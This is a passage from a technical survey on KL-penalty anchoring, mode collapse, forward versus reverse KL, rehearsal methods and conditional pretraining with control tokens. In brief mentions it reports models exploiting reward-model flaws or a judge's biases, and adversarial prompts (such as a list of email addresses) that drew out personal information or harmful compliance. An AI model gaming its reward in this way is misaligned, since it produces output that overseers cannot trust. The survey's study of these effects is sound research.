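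The log-odds formula also shows how a KL penalty affects conditionability. If extra context changes the reference model's odds between two answers but not their rewards, the optimum's log-odds shift by the same amount as the reference model's. In that sense, the penalty preserves the response to context. But at $\beta=0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 contributes 100 nats to the log-odds. An example in the prompt that triples the odds of the lower-reward answer contributes 1.1 nats, so it would take more than 90 such examples to cancel the gap. The optimum then behaves like a model with a very strong prior, which Sorensen and colleagues suggested as one explanation for lost steerability. Real rewards often change with the prompt, so this calculation applies most directly to context that the reward model ignores.

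*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its argument is that an exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. The mathematics is correct, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will in practice never appear in a sample. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better description, attributing the pressure towards collapse to the reward term and treating the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

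### When rewards are equal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, every correct answer usually scores 1 and every incorrect one 0. Two correct answers get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times the probability of another, the optimum does too. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the probability of incorrect answers but doesn't change this ratio. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the optimum approaches the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding every incorrect answer.

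GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity whenever the reference model strongly favours one correct answer. They want all high-reward answers to have high probability, and they propose a modified reward that achieves this. For a predictor, however, keeping the original odds between correct answers is right, because learning only that an answer is correct gives no reason to revise those odds. With equal rewards, the optimum is therefore faithful conditioning, and its spread over correct answers is as good or as poor as the reference model's.

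An entropy bonus, a common addition that directly rewards the model for spreading its probability, changes those odds. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength $\eta$ raises the reference probabilities to the power $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$. If $\eta=\beta$, odds of 15 to 1 shrink to about 4 to 1. This makes the outputs more varied but loses any calibration the reference model had.

### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

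Several researchers have tried forward KL as the penalty because it has a reputation for covering its target. Some developers may be using it unintentionally. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for reasoning models, includes a standard estimate of reverse KL. Zhang and Ba (2026) explain in *EMA Policy Gradient* that this estimate has the right value on average, but training follows its gradient, which is the gradient of forward KL.

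Apart from a constant, the objective with a forward-KL penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)+\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)$$

At the optimum, it must be impossible to gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. The gain from adding probability to an answer is $r(y)+\beta p(y)/\pi(y)$, so this quantity must equal the same number, $\Lambda$, for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,p(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

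where $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. There is generally no simple formula for $\Lambda$, but a computer can find it quickly. In the three-answer example it is exactly 1.5 at $\beta=1$, and about 0.603 at $\beta=0.01$.

| $\beta$ | Reverse-KL penalty (A, B, C) | Forward-KL penalty (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5%, 33.4%, 6.1% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.7% |
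| 0.1 | 42.4%, 57.6%, 0.05% | 39.7%, 58.7%, 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.009%, 99.99%, almost 0 | 5.8%, 94.0%, 0.17% |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the reverse-KL optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers much faster than the forward-KL optimum does. Under the forward-KL penalty, an answer whose reward is $g$ below the best keeps a probability of roughly $\beta p(y)/g$, which falls roughly in proportion to $\beta$. Under the reverse-KL penalty, its probability shrinks exponentially in $g/\beta$. At $\beta=0.001$, A would still have a probability of about 0.6% with a forward-KL penalty but less than $10^{-42}$ with a reverse-KL one. If two answers have equal rewards, both penalties leave their relative odds the same as in the reference model.

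The forward-KL penalty is much weaker than the reverse-KL penalty against outputs to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. Suppose a string of gibberish has a reference probability of one in a trillion but scores 1 because of a flaw in the reward model, while everything else scores 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum under the reverse-KL penalty gives the gibberish a probability of about two in 100 million. The optimum under the forward-KL penalty gives it 90%, because that penalty measures only how much probability the model has taken away from the reference model's usual outputs. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.036, the gibberish gets most of the probability under either penalty. A real training run might never sample such a string, and so never reach this optimum.

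Theorists have disagreed about whether the optimum can give probability to an answer whose reference probability is exactly zero. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the Relative Entropy Asymmetry*, claimed that it cannot under either penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive conditions under which it can with a forward-KL penalty, and a small example supports them. Suppose the reference model always gives one answer, which has reward 0, and never gives a second answer, which has reward 1. If the trained model gives the second answer with probability $q$, the objective at $\beta=0.5$ is $q+0.5\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0.5$. A follow-up to the 2023 paper, *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024), requires only that the optimum give some probability to everything the reference distribution does. Language models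 ordinarily give every string some probability, so the gibberish example is closer to practice.

### Does forward KL cover modes and reverse KL seek them?

The usual claim about the two directions of KL applies when a model is too simple to match a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate it by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. When they instead fitted a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, both directions recovered both peaks, because either divergence reaches zero only when the fit is exact. A large language model is probably closer to the second case.

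Adding a KL penalty differs from fitting a target, because the penalty helps determine the target. With a reverse-KL penalty, the objective reduces to minimising reverse KL to $\pi^*$. No such reduction exists for the forward-KL penalty. Minimising forward KL to some target $h$ means maximising $\sum_y h(y)\log\pi(y)$, the average log-probability of samples from $h$, as in supervised fine-tuning, whereas the reward term in the penalised objective is an average over the model's own samples. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed $h$ gives the penalised objective the same gradient as forward KL to $h$ unless the reward is constant. A developer who wants to minimise forward KL to $\pi^*$ has to train the model to imitate exact or approximate samples from $\pi^*$. Methods that sample many responses and fine-tune on the high-reward ones can be seen as rough versions of this.

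Nor are the two penalties as different as their names suggest. Daunas and colleagues proved, for losses in place of rewards, that a logarithmic transformation turns one problem into the other. Zhang and Ba give the version for language models: a forward-KL penalty with reward $r$ has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with reward

$$\tilde r(y)=-\beta\log(\Lambda-r(y))+\text{constant}$$

In the example at $\beta=0.01$, this transformation shrinks the gap between B and A from 0.1 to 0.035 and the gap between A and C from 0.5 to 0.018. A forward-KL penalty is equivalent to a reverse-KL penalty with a reward that preserves the ranking but, at small $\beta$, compresses most of the differences. The transformation differs from prompt to prompt because $\Lambda$ depends on all the rewards for a prompt, so a developer cannot apply one fixed formula to the reward model's output.

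The table shows that the slogan is an unreliable guide to choosing a penalty. At $\beta=0.01$ the forward-KL penalty keeps far more of A than the reverse-KL penalty does, which is consistent with the slogan. At $\beta=0.1$ it keeps slightly less of A and much more of the worthless C. The same $\beta$ also represents a different strength in each penalty. A reverse-KL penalty with $\beta$ of about 0.029 gives A and B the same odds as the forward-KL penalty does at 0.01, while leaving C less than one chance in a billion. A developer who wants to keep several good answers may therefore do as well by strengthening the reverse-KL penalty as by switching to forward KL. The forward-KL penalty's main advantage is that its optimum changes gradually with $\beta$, so setting $\beta$ too small does less damage.

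### Collapse that comes from training

The formulas describe a perfectly trained model, and real training can miss the optimum in either direction. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows that, in the reverse-KL case, a model's objective falls short of the maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Suppose two correct answers have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, so that the optimum is an even split. A model that always gives the same one has a KL divergence of 0.69 from that optimum. At $\beta=0.001$, this lowers its objective by only 0.0007, whereas a correct answer earns 1. The training signal to restore the missing answer is therefore very weak, and random variation between batches could easily outweigh it.

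GX-Chen and colleagues observed collapse under nearly these conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. A strong enough initial preference could make the optimum put nearly all its probability on 1, but it could not explain the runs that settled on 2, so some of the collapse must have come from the training process.

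The idea that reverse KL seeks modes may still be partly right about training. The model learns from its own samples, so once it stops producing an answer, it gets no more feedback on that answer and is unlikely to start producing it again. GX-Chen and colleagues' flexible distribution did recover both peaks, but it had only 100 outcomes and began with equal probability on each. A language model chooses among far more texts and begins with a strong preference for some of them.

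Stopping training early has the opposite effect. When $\beta$ is very small, a model that stops well short of the optimum will usually be more varied than the optimum. Hubinger and colleagues note that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Readers may therefore learn little about the finished model's distribution from the $\beta$ a developer reports. Many developers penalise each token separately, whereas the formulas here assume a penalty on the whole response. Zhang and Ba show that the token-level version ignores how a token affects the divergence of later ones, so its optimum need not be the Gibbs distribution.

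When rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, the policy that maximises the objective puts most of its probability on the highest-reward answer, so a better optimiser would make this collapse more complete. To prevent it, a developer has to change $\beta$, the reward or the reference model. Among equally rewarded answers, the objective preserves the reference model's relative probabilities, so any further collapse is a training failure that more samples or a better algorithm might fix. Most released models have probably undergone both kinds of collapse to some degree, and it is impossible to tell from their final outputs alone how much each contributed.

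## Anchoring to the base model in practice

The formulas in the previous section assume that the KL divergence between two models is known. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples, and training with some common estimates moves the model in an unintended direction. Developers can anchor a model by penalizing divergence on each sampled token, by stopping training when total divergence reaches a limit, or by continuing to train on old text or on samples from the starting model.

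### Penalties on sampled tokens

Most implementations use one of two estimators, known as K1 and K3. With $\pi$ the probability that the model in training gives to the sampled token, and $p$ the reference model's probability for it, they are

$$K_1=\log\frac{\pi}{p},\qquad K_3=\frac{p}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{p}{\pi}$$

Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B 50% each, and the model in training gives A 80% and B 20%. K1 is 0.470 when the model samples A and −0.916 when it samples B, while K3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B. Weighted by the trained model's probabilities, both average 0.193, which is the reverse KL. Developers often prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less.

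An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, where the algorithm treats it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, where the software differentiates it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analyzed both choices in *A Comedy of Estimators* and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics at four penalty strengths between 0.05 and 1.

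| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero, so only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL plus an unwanted term | Partial or full collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

GRPO usually uses K3 in the loss, the setting that Zhang and Ba identified as following the forward-KL gradient. Of the two stable settings, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. For Qwen at a strength of 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These gains are in average accuracy, so they don't measure variety.

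The two directions of KL differ most when a model has almost stopped giving one of the answers. If the model above drifts to 99.9% for A and 0.1% for B, the forward-KL gradient pulls it back about 72 times as hard as the reverse-KL gradient. But with K3 in the loss, nearly all of that pull comes from the one sample in a thousand in which the model produces B, and most batches may contain no such sample, whereas samples from the reference model would contain B half the time. K3 also compares the two models only on continuations of text that the model in training wrote, so it doesn't cover lines of reasoning that this model has dropped.

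As mentioned earlier, a loss-side penalty also ignores how a token affects the divergence of later ones. Moving the penalty into the reward would account for this effect, but all three Qwen3 models in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* collapsed when trained that way. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses to one prompt. If every response in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty, and the division inflates those differences to the size of a normal difference between right and wrong answers. Shah and colleagues used an algorithm without this division, which may be why their reward-side penalty was stable.

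The paper's remedy is to normalise the rewards first and then subtract, for each token, the summed log-ratios from that token onward. The benefit depended on the model. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was:

| | No penalty | K3 in the loss | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

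The ordinary penalty helped the smaller model considerably but slightly hurt the larger one. Two papers that report "a KL penalty" may describe rather different tests.

### Stopping at a KL budget

A developer can also leave out the penalty, track the average log-ratio during training and keep the last checkpoint below some limit. In the best case, the trained model conditions perfectly on some property, and its KL divergence from the reference model is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the share of the reference model's responses with that property. A limit of 2 nats would then allow conditioning on a property found in about 14% of the reference model's responses.

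The budget limits the average divergence over prompts, so the model need not diverge in this way. It could match the reference model on nine prompts in ten and, on the tenth, always give a single response to which the reference model assigned a probability of two in a billion. That also averages 2 nats. Someone who wants a predictor would need to look at the divergence prompt by prompt.

### Rehearsal as forward KL

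Rehearsal means continuing to train on text that represents the old distribution. This anchors the model because, as with SFT, the next-token loss on samples from a distribution equals the forward KL to that distribution plus a constant. Training on samples from the base model therefore minimises forward KL to the base model, and training on pretraining text minimises forward KL to the distribution the base model was trained to match.

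When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, RLHF lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, so the developers mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the declines more than a stronger KL penalty did. However, training on pretraining text mainly protects the model's predictions about documents. It has no direct effect on the spread of replies that follow a chat template, where the reward causes most of the narrowing.

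### DPH-RL

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies rehearsal to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in order to preserve pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half of the problems but never the rest both have an average accuracy of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 99.6% and 50%. Reinforcement learning often raises average accuracy while lowering pass@k.

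Their method, DPH-RL, works as follows:

- Before training, the starting model attempts each problem eight times.
- Problems that it solves at least six times (seven for Qwen) go into a rehearsal set, with one stored correct response each.
- On the remaining problems, the model trains on reward alone, with no KL penalty.
- On the rehearsal set, it trains only to stay close to the starting model, using forward KL or JS divergence.

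With forward KL, the last step is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The JS version is gentler because it pushes the model less strongly toward a stored answer as the model's probability for that answer approaches zero.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries using the Bird dataset. They then tested it on Bird, a second SQL dataset called Spider, and six sets of mathematics problems not used in training. "Greedy" accuracy is measured on a single attempt in which the model always picks its most probable token. The mathematics column averages pass@k scores with $k$ between 8 and 64. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and neither the GRPO nor the DAPO run used a KL penalty.

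| | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| "Reverse KL" penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Both versions of DPH-RL kept the mathematics score at about its starting level, while the other methods lost 8 to 12 points. Their SQL scores at 16 attempts were still below the starting model's. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on mathematics, forward KL had an average pass@k of 70.4, compared with 67.7 for GRPO, and both had an average single-attempt accuracy of 41.4.

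Li and colleagues blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity, but their main comparison does not isolate the effect of KL direction. Their reverse-KL run penalizes every problem, while DPH-RL applies no penalty to the harder ones. They also say that the reverse-KL run follows the standard GRPO implementation. If this means K3 in the loss, that run was also following a token-level forward-KL gradient, and the important difference would be which model's samples the penalty used. Their runs with intermediate divergences give better evidence about direction because they use the same split and weight. As the divergence moved toward forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 and 83.6, then to 85.7 at forward KL. For each method, they kept the best of three runs by Bird pass@16, so the Bird figures are probably slightly too high for every method.

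Training also starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, rather than from a base model. The rehearsal set contains only this model's correct answers, so the anchor is the model's distribution conditional on the answer being correct, which is narrower than its full distribution.

### When forward KL lowers the score

Two papers from 2026 report worse results with forward KL. In the comparison from *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* mentioned earlier, forward KL with a K3-type estimator had a lower pass@16 than reverse KL on five of six benchmarks, averaging 47.8% against 52.4%. This counts against the mode-covering argument more than lower single-attempt accuracy would, because better coverage should improve pass@16. However, the penalty applied throughout training, including on problems where the model needed to change, and it used samples from the model being trained.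 DPH-RL anchors only where the model already succeeds and uses samples from the starting model.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, trained Qwen2-7B for helpful dialogue with two penalties, one for diverging from the initial model and one for diverging from the current policy, the recent version of the model that generated the latest batch of responses. Changing the second penalty from reverse to forward KL made training steadier but lowered the final reward across three random seeds. Since the first penalty was reverse KL in both cases, this result concerns how quickly a model should move between updates and is weak evidence about anchoring to a base model.

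### Why on-policy training forgets less

Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They attribute this to on-policy data, meaning samples from the model being trained, rather than to the KL penalty. Their finding does not contradict the case for forward KL, because SFT trains the model to cover the new dataset, not the base model's distribution.

A small calculation shows why the source of the data could matter so much. Suppose a base model solves a new kind of problem half the time. Of the models that always solve it, the nearest by reverse KL keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. It is 0.69 nats from the base model. Reinforcement learning can approach that model because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose instead that a developer fine-tunes on one expert solution that the base model would have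 written once in 10,000 attempts. A model that fits this solution perfectly is 9.2 nats away, though it solves the problem no more often than the first model. A larger change on the new task will probably disturb more of the model's behavior on other tasks, although the calculation does not prove this.

Rehearsal in DPH-RL is also supervised training, but the text comes from the starting model, so it covers the distribution that the method aims to preserve. Both findings therefore support training on text to which the original model assigns high probability. On-policy training reduces forgetting but does not prevent it. GRPO trains a model on its own samples, and Li and colleagues' GRPO run still lost 8 points on mathematics.

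### What a stronger anchor costs

The anchor's effect depends as much on which problems it covers as on its strength. In the SQL experiment, raising the weight of the JS term from 0.01 to 0.2 improved both greedy accuracy on Bird, from 59.8 to 62.8, and pass@16, from 68.1 to 72.4. Extending the anchor to all 8,958 training problems, so that each was used for both reward and rehearsal, raised pass@16 to 76.6, slightly above the starting model. But greedy accuracy fell to 57.4, 5.4 points below the best setting and 1.1 below GRPO. A much smaller anchor, using all eight stored responses to each of the 692 problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight, did nearly as well on both measures, with greedy accuracy of 61.4 and pass@16 of 73.5.

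Uniform penalties seem to start hurting performance sooner. Li and colleagues' reverse-KL runs no longer beat DAPO once the penalty weight exceeded 0.02, and Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell with both of their stable estimators as the penalty grew.

He and colleagues give the clearest figures on helpfulness. They trained one model with ordinary PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, using a weight of 0.03 on divergence from the initial model. Its responses beat the initial model's 80.9% of the time. Two variants with a second penalty towards the current policy had effective weights on the initial model of only 0.006 and 0.009, and won 88.4% and 90.4% of the time. The gap of 8 to 10 points is an upper-end guess at how much the stronger anchor lowered the win rate, because the variants also used a higher learning rate. The same model supplied the training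 reward and judged the responses, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its biases. In He and colleagues' main method, removing the initial model from the penalty led to needlessly long responses, 8% of which never ended properly.

### Solution diversity, calibration and steerability

The main evaluations in these experiments measure accuracy, pass@k, reward and win rates. They show that some anchors preserve solution diversity and performance on unrelated tasks. They do not test calibration or in-context steerability, and pass@k is a poor substitute for either. If a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 20%, that answer appears at least once in 16 samples 97% of the time, so tripling its probability would hardly change pass@16.

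Li and colleagues came closest to testing a whole distribution. They built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles, then sampled 32 answers per question after further training. With GRPO and a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved considerably more styles. This is good evidence about coverage, but the test counted styles without checking whether each kept its original share.

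The closest evidence on steerability is still Dierking and colleagues' experiment, in which a stronger penalty helped under DPO but gave mixed results under RLHF. There are reasons to doubt that DPH-RL would do better without changes. Its rehearsal set favours problems on which the starting model is already confident, and it discards the wrong answers that a calibrated model should still give some probability. Survey questions have no correct answer to filter by, so a developer would have to use unfiltered samples for rehearsal, drawn under many contexts to preserve how the model responds to context. Measuring k-shot loss and calibration error on the starting model, an unanchored model and an anchored one would resolve much of this uncertainty, and for open models of this size it would take far less compute than the training did.

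## Pretraining with control tokens that mark desirable text

The methods in the previous section keep later training from narrowing the model's distribution. Conditional pretraining instead uses pretraining to make the model's output controllable. Developers mark each piece of training text as desirable or undesirable, and the model learns to predict text given its mark. A user who wants desirable text then supplies the matching mark. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss throughout, so nothing in training rewards the model for concentrating on a few outputs.

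The idea goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers began each training document with a code for a property such as its source, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) recount in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used codes for quality instead of source. Theirs is early work on very small models, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens. The procedure is:

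1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code.
2. Score every segment with a classifier or another automatic checker.
3. Put a "good" token before each segment whose score meets a threshold, and a "bad" token before the others.
4. Leave a random 1% of segments unmarked.
5. Train on the result, control tokens included, with the next-token loss.
6. To generate text, start with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero, so that the model cannot switch.

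They found that marking each segment worked much better than marking whole documents, as CTRL's developers had done.

### Why the model still learns the whole distribution

Suppose that 50% of the sentences people write about a referee praise him, 30% criticize him and 20% insult him, and that a classifier marks only the insults as bad. Bayes' rule gives the distribution after the good token:

$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

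Praise gets 62.5%, criticism 37.5% and insults nothing. Praise and criticism keep their original odds of five to three. After the bad token, the model predicts an insult. Since the loss also covers the control tokens, the model learns that 80% of these sentences are good, and weighting the two cases by 80% and 20% returns the original 50%, 30% and 20%:

$$p(x)=p(\text{good})\,p(x\mid\text{good})+p(\text{bad})\,p(x\mid\text{bad})$$

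A perfectly trained model therefore loses no information about the original text. It represents the same distribution in two parts, and the user can choose one of them.

The same equation describes how the mark interacts with context. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. If the user states the source, the model no longer has to infer it, but the context still informs the rest of the prediction.

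Given its good token, an ideal conditional model has the same kind of distribution as the optimum of reinforcement learning with equal rewards and a very weak KL penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) accordingly treats RLHF and conditional pretraining as two ways of conditioning a model on evidence about human preferences. In practice, the two approaches may produce very different distributions. Reinforcement learning rarely recovers an answer that the model has stopped producing, whereas in conditional pretraining a rare but acceptable sentence keeps appearing in the data, however low a probability the model currently assigns it.

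Deleting every insult from the corpus also leaves 62.5% praise and 37.5% criticism, so for a single sentence, filtering and marking give the same target. They differ for longer texts and in what the model learns. A marked corpus contains many acceptable sentences that follow offensive ones, so the model can learn how people respond calmly to an insult. Korbak and colleagues' filter removed whole documents with a low average score, and many of these examples with them. A model trained on marked text can still predict what an offensive writer would say next, which someone simulating a real online discussion would need.

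### The 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for three tasks. For toxicity, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal information, a detector counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. For code style, a program counted violations of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python. The same tools then scored 4,096 samples from each finished model, and the average is that model's misalignment score.

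"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other objectives. The capability scores below are averages across the tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, after fine-tuning on each task.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Same as other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
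| Conditional training | Marks it as bad | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Removes the document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers its probability | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to a predicted score | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The misalignment score on toxicity was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering scored better than conditional training on code style, but it reduced capability more than any other method on both code style and personal information. Across all three tasks, conditional training was the only new objective that no other one beat on both misalignment and capability.

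Korbak and colleagues measured capability mainly by the KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a code model for the Python task. They drew samples from the larger model and averaged the log-ratio of its probability to the small model's. This forward KL comes closer to testing a predictor than GLUE does, but it tests only the predictions that follow the good token, because they put that token before every sample. It also penalizes models for avoiding toxic text. GPT-3 sometimes writes such text, so a model that gave it zero probability after the good token would have an infinite divergence. They acknowledge that the measure favors models trained the way GPT-3 was. A fairer test of the whole distribution would be the loss on ordinary held-out text, with the predictions after the good and bad tokens weighted by the model's own estimate of each token's probability.

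The benchmarks that required no further training gave mixed results. Conditional training produced slightly more accurate predictions of a passage's last word than ordinary pretraining did. It did worse than ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where filtering and both regression methods matched or beat conditional training. Its samples used a slightly less varied vocabulary than the ordinary model's, but showed nothing close to mode collapse.

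For the adversarial tests, InstructGPT wrote prompts meant to provoke bad outputs, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples for each new round. After ten rounds, average scores for toxicity and personal information were as little as a tenth as high with conditional training as with ordinary pretraining. The scores were still rising, however, and results for the most effective prompts were mixed. On toxicity, the most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal information, the conditional model did worse, scoring 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. The prompt that worked on the conditional model was a list of five similar email addresses. A good predictor would expect such a list to continue, and here that pattern affected the output more than the good token did.

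The threshold determines which segments count as "good". A stricter threshold makes the good token more informative but leaves fewer segments to learn it from. For personal information and code style, Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at zero detected problems. For toxicity, they chose a probability of about 0.00056, roughly a twenty-fifth of the average for the ordinary model's samples. Many sentences marked bad were therefore probably harmless, and the bad token meant something closer to "not among the cleanest sentences" than "toxic". They compared several thresholds for both conditional training and filtering, and selected the settings by misalignment score and KL from GPT-3. They report results on the same measures, which may make the two methods look slightly better than they are.

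### The need for unmarked text

A model trained only on marked text has never seen unmarked text, which is what most users will give it. Korbak and colleagues found that leaving 1% of segments unmarked slightly lowered the KL divergence from GPT-3 and hardly changed the misalignment score. They conjecture that the divergence was higher with full marking because GPT-3's samples contain no control tokens and so differ in format from the training text. This is consistent with the evaluation in the two prose tasks, which put one good token at the start of each sample and none before the later sentences.

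Gao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from much larger models, using a different kind of mark. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they leave the mark out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict it. They trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. When tested without the marks, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained only on marked documents averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. Mixing in 10% unmarked documents raised the average to 56.4. Saving the unmarked documents for the last 10% of training, which they recommend, gave an average of 56.7.

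Google marked toxicity in only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues report that this worked well. A developer may therefore be able to mark only the text whose score is reliable, and have the model learn the overall distribution from the unmarked text.

MeCo improved benchmark scores but not prediction. Its average score of 56.7 after 160 billion training tokens equals what an ordinary model reached after 240 billion. But its perplexity on held-out text, a measure of next-token loss on which lower is better, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary pretraining on the same amount of data and 12.9 on the larger amount. The model trained with marks therefore predicts ordinary text about as well as one trained without them on the same amount of data, and the saving in data applies only to the benchmarks. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, although they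 estimate that the variation between runs would be small.

### Whether the marks survive post-training

Korbak and colleagues did not turn their models into assistants, and Gao and colleagues did not study post-training. Korbak and colleagues did compare marking text from the start of pretraining with marking it later. They trained some models on ordinary text for 50% or 90% of the token budget, then switched to a feedback objective for the rest. On personal information, conditional training throughout gave a misalignment score of 0.0013. The best late-starting model scored 0.0018 when the feedback objective had half the budget and 0.0023 when it had a tenth. The adversary needed ten rounds to push the fully conditional model to the score that a late-starting model reached after one.

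Part of this gap may come from adding tokens that the model has never seen. Introducing them made both misalignment and capability worse for about the first 100 million tokens, close to a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. Korbak and colleagues also tried RLHF with a KL penalty but left it out because the results they got did not match those of supervised fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about how conditional pretraining compares with a well-tuned version of the standard recipe.

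In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. They then tested the models after instruction tuning, using data that included some tagged examples so that tuning would not erase the tag's association with harmful text. At inference, the prompt does not include the tag. A search procedure called SafeBeam extends several candidate replies in parallel, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and chooses the most probable of the rest.

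After instruction tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. After one more round of fine-tuning, on school mathematics, an ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. A model pretrained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons complied with 20.0%, and adding the tags and SafeBeam reduced this to about 8%. So the tags still worked after fine-tuning on data that contained none. Models trained only on the safest text complied more often than the ordinary model, at 43.8%, which supports marking text rather than filtering it. Average scores on standard benchmarks barely differed between training sets.

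Maini and colleagues also report a rate of about 30% for a model trained with the tag only during instruction tuning, and they conclude that tags have to be present in pretraining. But the 8% figure comes from their complete method, which includes the rewritten data, while the comparison model had standard pretraining, so the gap between 30% and 8% probably overstates the effect of when the tags were introduced.

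*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the same size that began training on the tags and rewritten data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. With SafeBeam, the models that began at the start were safest as base models, after instruction tuning and after the mathematics fine-tuning. With ordinary sampling, beginning at 20% or 60% often worked better. Models that began earlier also saw more tagged text, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

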